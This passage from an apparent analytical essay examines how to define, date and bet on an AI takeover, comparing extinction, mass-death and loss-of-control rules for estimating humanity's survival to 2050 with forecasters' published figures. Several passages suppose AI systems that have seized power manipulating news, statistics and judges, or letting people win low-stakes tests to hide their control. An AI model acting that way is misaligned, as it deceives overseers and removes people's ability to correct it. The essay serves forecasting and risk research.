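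An open conflict would be much easier to date than a slow decline, but its date wouldn't necessarily be when people lost control, because they might win. Jedlička's argument is also stronger for the early stages. Workers and soldiers have been able to resist unwelcome changes because they were needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

### Which day to record

Even a takeover in which AI systems visibly seize power can have more than one date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the *point of no return*, after which people trying to reduce the danger can do little about it. This could come years before AI systems hold political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers are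 about to build and release their own. In another, persuasive AI has made politics so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously.

If people pass such a point in 2048 and AI systems seize power in 2053, dating the takeover from the seizure means the world survived to 2050, while using Kokotajlo's date means it did not. His date is the right one for deciding when to act, since work done after it comes too late, but it works poorly for settling a forecast because people in 2048 would probably not notice anything. Kokotajlo allows that people's influence might fade over several years and may already have begun to do so.

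Sienicki and Sienicki break gradual disempowerment into three steps, in which people transfer important decisions to AI systems, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step could have its own date, and only the last makes the loss permanent. The last step is also the hardest to observe, because people can lose the ability to regain influence while nobody is trying to regain it.

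Dating a gradual loss of control is a problem mainly when people survive it. In a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, Andrew Critch gives a 40 per cent chance that humanity will cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to human extinction, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In that case, the world would have ended by 2050, even if the exact year in which people lost control was unknown.

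### Why output is a poor measure

Economic output, which statisticians already measure, would not work as a substitute for all this, as a bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, shows. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the result will be very good or very bad. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation.

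Ignoring interest, Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of such a year is one in six. Output would have to grow by about 7.2 per cent a year to quadruple in twenty years, and at 3 per cent it would not double.

The terms cover production that official statistics might miss. If autonomous AI systems were building large amounts of things in outer space, Caplan would try to count that output, even if no human made, bought or used any of it. Karnofsky had in mind misaligned systems that produced for their own purposes, or for mysterious reasons, without enriching or attacking people.

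World output cannot show whether people or AI systems are in charge. If people in 2044 produced 10 per cent less than in 2024, and AI systems outside human control produced 3.5 times the 2024 world total, output would be 4.4 times its 2024 level and Karnofsky would win the bet. He would also win if AI under human control had made everyone four times richer. If AI systems took over peacefully and output only tripled, Caplan would win. The terms still suit Karnofsky's purpose, because he wanted them to cover many kinds of upheaval.

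Leaving out what AI systems make for themselves doesn't solve the problem, because a statistician would have to decide whose purposes each factory and data centre served. Anyone who could do that would already know who controlled the economy.

### Who would settle the question

Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, who trusts him, and has named three backup adjudicators in case he dies or becomes incapacitated. That arrangement is reasonable for a bet about output, but it would not be enough for a bet about a takeover, because an honest judge might still be deceived.

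*Bets on an Extreme Future* lists conditions that would make a bet hard to settle, including human extinction, an extreme dystopia, and manipulation of the bettors' minds. A takeover with survivors could combine the last two. The AI systems could manipulate people without altering their brains, by controlling the news and statistics and the software that a judge used to check them.

One proposal in *long list of ai questions* is to have vague questions about AI settled by a *resolution council*, a group of people willing to make a subjective judgement when the time comes. A council could decide whether an adviser that everybody obeyed was "in control", as long as it could trust its evidence and its members were free to say what they thought, but both conditions might fail after a takeover.

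Traders in a play-money market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, bet on what probability of an AI catastrophe would have been the right one to give in 2023. The market's creator plans to settle it in 2100 by polling philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences. A reader asked what should happen if the creator was dead by then. If AI systems had taken over and left people alive, some of those systems might be among the voters.

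A judge's verdict that no takeover has happened is weaker evidence than a verdict that one has, because AI systems that had taken over might fool the judge. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20 per cent chance of a takeover by 2050, and that the judge would miss half of all takeovers but never report one that had not occurred. A report of a takeover would then certainly be correct, but after a report of none there would still be an 11 per cent chance that one had happened (0.1 ÷ 0.9).

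It might be better to rely less on what people believe in 2050 and more on what they can do. In a trial based on Chin and colleagues' definition of control, people would set a goal that the AI systems would not have chosen, such as replacing one of those systems, and see whether they could achieve it. Governments could repeat the trial every year, starting now. If people failed, that would be strong evidence that they had lost control. Success would be weaker evidence that they still had it, because AI systems that were in charge could let people succeed whenever little was at stake.

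### Why a market would get the price wrong

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, and *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows how much this distorts the price. A contract that pays $1 if a die comes up four, five or six is worth 50 cents. If the buyer gets her money back when the die comes up one, three of the five remaining numbers win, so the contract is worth 60 cents.

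If extinction cancels every bet in the same way, the break-even price of a contract on any event is the probability of that event *given that humanity survives*. For a contract on extinction, that price is zero, however likely extinction is. The same post suggests that this is a large part of why the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi offer no contracts on extinction. Similarly, Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that in his bet with Yudkowsky he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended.

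After a takeover with survivors, traders might be alive to collect, but money might be of little use to them. Let *t* be the probability of a takeover, and let *u* be what a dollar would be worth to a trader after one, as a fraction of what it would be worth otherwise. If she cares only about expected value, and ignoring interest, she breaks even on a contract that pays $1 after a takeover at a price of

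*c* = *tu* / (1 − *t* + *tu*).

If money keeps its full value after a takeover, *u* is 1 and the price equals the probability. If money becomes worthless, the price is zero. With a 20 per cent chance of takeover and money worth a quarter as much afterwards, the price is about 6 cents. An onlooker could not tell from that price whether traders thought a takeover unlikely or expected to have little use for their winnings. The error would be smaller if the market settled on the day of the takeover and money stayed useful for some years. Awarding points for accuracy instead of money does not remove the error, since a forecaster who expects to be dead or powerless has little use for points either.

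Robin Hanson proposed a way round the problem in *Refuge Markets*. He imagined a shelter in a mine, with years of food and a permanent population of eighty, and tickets that each gave the holder a place in it on a particular date. People could trade the tickets before any disaster, and the price would rise with the chance of a disaster that the shelter would help them survive. A commenter replied that if a disaster was near, those in power would confiscate the tickets. The tickets would also be of little use for predicting an AI takeover, because nobody would need a shelter in a peaceful takeover and the AI systems might find the shelter in a violent one.

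*futarchy xrisks and near misses* treats collecting the winnings as the smaller problem. The larger problem it raises is that people are very irrational about existential risks, and that markets do little to correct them. In most markets, people who are often wrong lose money and either learn or leave. A permanent takeover can happen only once, so traders who misjudge it have no series of losses to learn from.

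## How the choice of rule changes estimates of survival to 2050

Suppose that somebody could recognise any takeover and would report it honestly. A forecaster could then use whichever rule she liked, and her estimate of survival to 2050 would depend on four numbers:

- *T* is the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2050.
- *e* is the share of those takeovers that eventually lead to human extinction.
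- *f* is the share of those extinctions that are complete by 2050.
- *X* is the chance that something other than a takeover, such as an engineered pandemic, ends the world by 2050.

To keep the sums simple, we assume that every takeover is permanent and that no future contains both a takeover in *T* and a disaster in *X*.

Under the extinction rule, a takeover counts only if it leads to extinction and the last person dies in time. The probability of that is *T* × *e* × *f*, so the chance of survival is

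1 − (*Tef* + *X*).

Under the control rule, every takeover counts, and the chance of survival is

1 − (*T* + *X*).

Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels *X* and leaves a gap of *T*(1 − *ef*). If two forecasters agree about AI but disagree about the risk of pandemics, their estimates of survival will differ, but changing the rule will move both by the same amount.

This example sets *X* to zero, *T* to 20 per cent, *e* to 25 per cent and *f* to 60 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, although 25 per cent is also Greenblatt's estimate of the share of takeovers that nobody survives. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain a takeover. Fifty of those takeovers lead to extinction, 30 of them by 2050. The world therefore survives to 2050 in 970 futures under the extinction rule and in 800 under the control rule.

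The table adds two other invented forecasters, still with *X* at zero.

| Forecaster's view | *T* | *e* | *f* | Survival, extinction rule | Survival, control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most takeovers leave survivors | 20% | 25% | 60% | 97% | 80% |
| A takeover kills everyone, and soon | 20% | 95% | 95% | About 82% | 80% |
| A takeover is very unlikely | 1% | 25% | 60% | 99.85% | 99% |

### Who is moved most by the rule

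The choice of rule most affects the estimates of people who think a takeover is likely but expect it to leave survivors. Someone who shared the first forecaster's views about death but put the chance of takeover at 60 per cent would report 91 per cent survival under the extinction rule and 40 per cent under the control rule. Her views could therefore seem optimistic or pessimistic depending on the rule, which her readers might not know.

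The choice of rule hardly changes the estimates of people who expect a takeover to kill everyone quickly. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quotes Soares telling an interviewer in October 2026 that he saw a chance of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". If 95 per cent of takeovers killed everyone within that decade, a 50 per cent chance of extinction would imply about a 53 per cent chance of takeover. His estimate of survival to 2036 would then be at most 50 per cent if only extinction counts as the end of the world, and at most 47 per cent if any takeover does. Neither figure could be higher for 2050.

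The choice of rule also makes little difference, in percentage points, to the estimates of people who think a takeover very unlikely, but it changes the risk by a large factor. The third forecaster's risk in the table rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The first forecaster's rises in the same proportion, from 3 to 20 per cent, because the ratio is 1/(*ef*) whatever the value of *T*. The third forecaster's choice of rule matters to a government deciding whether to spend more on AI safety or on preventing pandemics, though not to a reader who only wants to know whether the world will probably survive.

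The formulas can also show when beliefs are inconsistent. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* gives the period as a few decades. Suppose he meant extinction through takeover and also accepted the first forecaster's figures, under which 15 per cent of takeovers end in extinction by the deadline. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would then require a 67 per cent chance of takeover, and a 20 per cent chance would require 133 per cent, which is impossible. Anyone who gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction by 2050 must therefore think that takeovers are deadlier or quicker than the first forecaster does, or that much of the danger comes from something else, such as people misusing AI.

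### Adding the mass-death rule

For the mass-death rule, let *d* be the share of takeovers in which deaths pass the chosen threshold by 2050, and let *M* be the chance that something else kills that many people. The chance of survival is then

1 − (*Td* + *M*).

An extinction passes any threshold, so *d* can't be smaller than *ef*, and it can't be larger than 1. If takeovers are the only danger, an estimate under this rule must lie between the estimates under the other two rules.

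If the world ends when at least half of all people die, the estimate of survival depends on how deaths are spread across takeovers. Greenblatt's figures, in round numbers, are that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone and that the average toll is half of humanity. If the average is exactly half, anything from 25 to 75 per cent of takeovers could kill at least half of all people. If the chance of a takeover, *T*, is 20 per cent and those deaths all come before 2050, the chance of survival is between 85 and 95 per cent.

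The control rule is not always the most pessimistic once other dangers are included. *M* will usually be larger than *X*, because many wars and pandemics that could kill a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people alive and in charge. Suppose the mass-death threshold is a tenth of humanity, six in ten takeovers would reach it, and other disasters have a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If *T* is 20 per cent, the chance of survival under the mass-death rule is 78 per cent. Under the control rule it is 80 per cent if none of those other disasters ends human control.

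Forecasters need to take the same care with *X*, which is equal under the extinction and control rules only if it covers nothing but human extinction. A forecaster who thinks scattered survivors of a nuclear war would have lost control of their future needs a larger *X* for the control rule.

### Christiano's estimates

In 2023, Christiano gave separate estimates for takeover, death and lasting damage, so readers can apply several rules to one person's beliefs. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

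| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later on, by smarter AI systems that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

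The 46 per cent is the sum of the 22 per cent for takeover, the 9 per cent for deaths from other causes, and 15 per cent for other ways of ruining the future during a period of very fast change. His examples of these other ways include a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and people driving themselves crazy.

Christiano's figures imply that most people would die in at least half of AI takeovers. Dividing 11 by 22 gives one half, but one reader pointed out that this leaves out later deaths. The 11 per cent is part of the 20 per cent, so it covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Christiano did not put the same limit on the 22 per cent, though he thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within those ten years. If AI systems took over in the ninth year and most people died in the fifteenth, the 22 per cent would include the takeover but the 11 per cent would not include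 the deaths. If such late deaths had a 3 per cent chance, most people would die in 14 out of 22 takeovers, or 64 per cent.

A takeover that kills six billion people and spares two billion counts towards the 11 per cent, so 11/22 is not the value of *e* either. Christiano gave no figure for everyone dying. A commenter using his estimates guessed that everyone dies in fewer than 70 per cent of the futures in which most people die, which would put the probability of extinction below 14 per cent.

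His figures lead to these chances that the world is still going ten years after powerful AI arrives:

| Rule | What counts as the end | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | Over 86%, on the commenter's guess |
| Mass death, with a threshold of half | Most people die | 80% |
| Control | A takeover, or mass death from other causes | 69% |
| Control, read as broadly as possible | All irreversible damage | 54% |

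In the 69 per cent estimate, mass death from other causes counts as the end of human control, roughly as it did for Christiano. He said he had implicitly assumed that the chance of most people dying from those causes was close to the chance of extinction, but that he wasn't sure this was right.

The 54 per cent is probably too low for the control rule, because a human dictator who used obedient AI to create a permanent dystopia would ruin the future but still be in control of it. Another reader objected to sorting all futures into good ones and irreversibly damaged ones. An immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then lose power, and people could still build a wonderful civilisation afterwards.

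Christiano warned people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and only the 15 per cent had much to do with his job. He said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Variation that large could easily exceed the difference between 69 and 80 per cent if he gave the two figures on different days. On any single day, though, he should still give extinction a lower probability than mass death, because extinction always involves mass death.

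One commenter who gave similar estimates left a third of the probability unassigned, in case what happened didn't fit any category. That left a 24 per cent chance of takeover, a 31 per cent chance of doom including misuse, and a 36 per cent chance that things would be fine. The commenter expected many people to live reasonably well in about half of takeovers, and put the chance of everyone dying at 15 to 20 per cent. The chance of survival under the extinction rule is then 80 to 85 per cent if everyone survives in the unassigned third, but 47 to 52 per cent if nobody does. How the unassigned third is treated therefore changes this commenter's estimate more than the choice of rule does.

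### Estimates that assume nobody acts

A figure for *T* has to allow for everything people might do to prevent a takeover, as Christiano's 22 per cent does. The table gives his estimate of 15 per cent for takeover by AI systems that humans build. He thought this would be more like 50 per cent if nobody made any effort to avoid it, but added that it was hard to say what "no effort" would mean, since companies will want products that do what customers ask.

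Another commenter put the chance that things would go badly above 95 per cent if the efforts of governments and companies fell short. If the commenter also saw an even chance of that happening, and no danger otherwise, the overall risk would be about 48 per cent. Someone who used the 95 per cent as *T* would then report a 5 per cent chance of survival under the control rule, instead of about 52 per cent.

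### Buterin's figures and a critic's

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12 per cent and at least a 9 per cent chance of human extinction by 2050, according to a commenter who heard him on the podcast *Doom Debates*. The commenter thought the second figure was much too close to the first. Buterin's figures imply that, if doom happens, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that it will be extinction by 2050. The same chance is 17 per cent on the commenter's own figures, which were a p(doom) of 60 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2050.

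Doom means extinction by 2050 only if it arrives before 2050, it is the kind that kills everyone, and the killing finishes in time. If these three conditions are equally likely, each given the ones before it, Buterin's numbers require at least a 91 per cent chance of each (0.91³ is about 0.75), while the critic's require only about 55 per cent. For someone who accepts Greenblatt's 25 per cent extinction share, the combined chance would be only 25 per cent even if every takeover came early and every extinction were quick, far below the 75 per cent that Buterin's numbers require.

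The critic cited Christiano's estimates in support. Dividing Christiano's 20 per cent for mass death by his 46 per cent for irreversible damage gives 43 per cent, and allowing for survivors of mass death brings that below 30 per cent. The figure could be lower still, because powerful AI might arrive in 2045 and cause an extinction that was complete only in 2054. This shows that Buterin disagrees with Christiano, but not which of them is right. Buterin's ratio would make sense for someone who thought that superhuman AI would probably be safe, but that if it wasn't, it would arrive soon and kill everyone. Such a person would largely share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what a takeover would be like, but would think one much less likely.

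Under the extinction rule, the two forecasters give similar estimates of the chance of survival to 2050. Buterin's is at most 91 per cent and the critic's is 90, even though the critic's p(doom) is five times Buterin's. Their estimates might be far apart under the control rule, but calculating the gap requires knowing how much of each p(doom) falls before 2050. If doom includes every extinction and every permanent loss of control, Buterin's estimate must be between 88 and 91 per cent, while the critic's could be anywhere from 40 to 90.

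What Buterin meant by doom also matters. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that an earlier figure of his "specifically means AI takeover". If he meant the same on the podcast, the 12 per cent fits the control rule well, except that it has no date.

News reports often put such figures side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's figure for extinction alongside Amodei's 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton's figure can go into the extinction formula once it has a deadline, but Amodei's can't go into any of the three formulas without a guess about which outcomes he would count as going that badly.

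A low figure for extinction can also make people sound more hopeful than they are. In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) complains that discussions of doom do not count many existential catastrophes as doom. If AI systems left humanity the Solar System and took the other four billion reachable galaxies for themselves, most people would probably not call it doom, but humanity would have lost most of its potential. With the first forecaster's inputs, a listener who hears "3 per cent" and assumes it includes such futures underestimates the risk by 17 percentage points.

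### How the arrival of powerful AI changes the estimate

The arrival date of powerful AI affects both *T* and *f*. If it arrives late, a takeover by 2050 is less likely, and any that does happen leaves less time for everyone to die by then. The invented schedule below is one way to get a 20 per cent chance of takeover and an *f* of 60 per cent, with *e* still at 25 per cent.

| When AI systems take over | Chance | Share of extinctions complete by the end of 2050 | Chance of takeover and extinction by then |
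|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2034 | 5% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 2035–2042 | 5% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 2043–2050 | 10% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Total | 20% | 60% | 3.0% |

If progress is slower and every takeover happens eight years later, half of the takeovers fall after 2050, so *T* drops to 10 per cent, and *f* drops to 55 per cent. Survival rises from 80 to 90 per cent under the control rule and from 97 to 98.6 per cent under the extinction rule. A forecaster who changes her mind about dates therefore has much more reason to revise her estimate if she uses the control rule. Under both rules, the estimate leaves out the takeovers that still happen after 2050.

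Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and on that condition gave 2050 as the median date, which together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The median superforecaster's date, on the same condition, was 2047. The definition was demanding, since AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

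People at the February 2026 summit on existential risk expected AGI much sooner. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of it was 2033, which leaves seventeen years before 2050 for a takeover and whatever follows.

Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024) also suggests an early date for AGI, but it combines AGI with war. By November 2025, 99 forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. If the two are independent and the chance of a major conflict is 30 per cent, the chance of no AGI is about 7 per cent (5 ÷ 0.7). If the chance of conflict is 60 per cent, the chance of no AGI rises to 12.5 per cent. On either assumption, these forecasters thought AGI by 2050 far more likely than the institute's experts did, though some of the difference may come from the definitions.

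Suppose that AGI, if it arrives by 2050, has a one-in-four chance of leading to a takeover by then, and that *ef* is 15 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance of AGI, *T* is 10 per cent, and survival is 90 per cent under the control rule and 98.5 per cent under the extinction rule. With a 93 per cent chance of AGI, *T* is about 23 per cent, and survival is about 77 per cent under the control rule and 96.5 per cent under the extinction rule. Using one in four for both groups probably overstates the risk for the institute's experts, because AGI that arrives in 2049 has little time to take over by 2050.

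A forecaster can be quite sure that the world will reach 2050 and still expect disaster later in the century. Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, interviewed the science educator Justin Helps, who put the probability of doom at 5 per cent by 2040 and 70 per cent by 2100. Helps thought an AI able to kill everyone would be about 95 per cent likely to do it, so his 2040 figure is low mainly because he doubts that such an AI will exist by then. If the other 65 percentage points were spread evenly over the sixty years after 2040, his figure for 2050 would be about 16 per cent.

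*f* also depends on how quickly the killing is expected to happen. IBTimes UK reports that RAND's analysts expected an extinction threat to develop over long timescales. If they are right, *f* is low for takeovers in the 2040s, which raises estimated survival under the extinction rule but makes no difference under the control rule.

### The survival-stories estimate

Some estimates count losses that fall between extinction and loss of control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, calculate the chance that AI destroys humanity by listing four ways in which people might avoid it:

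- In a *technical plateau*, the science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research.
- With *alignment*, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- With *oversight*, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The calculation multiplies each safeguard's chance of failing, assuming the previous ones have failed. The table gives the chance that each safeguard works, according to five imaginary people.

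| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and his co-authors reject the strong optimist's view because each safeguard faces serious obstacles, and they conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 per cent. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working. They report that this person would put the risk at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be about 32 per cent (0.75⁴).

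None of these figures can serve as *T*, because of what Cappelen and colleagues mean by "destroyed". Their definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. It excludes what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but leave people much freedom in their personal lives. People whom AI systems kept captive for the systems' own purposes would count as destroyed, but prosperous people whom AI systems had outcompeted in the economy would not. The control rule counts both cases.

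The figures also cover a few thousand years. A technical plateau is much more likely to last until 2050 than for millennia, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that doubts about today's methods may be more relevant to the next few decades. If the moderate optimist raised the chance of a technical plateau from 50 to 80 per cent for the period to 2050 and changed nothing else, the risk would fall from 6.25 to 2.5 per cent. If this person also saw a 10 per cent chance that AI systems would permanently take political control by 2050 while leaving private life alone, the chance of survival would be 97.5 per cent by the paper's definition and 87.5 per cent under the control rule.
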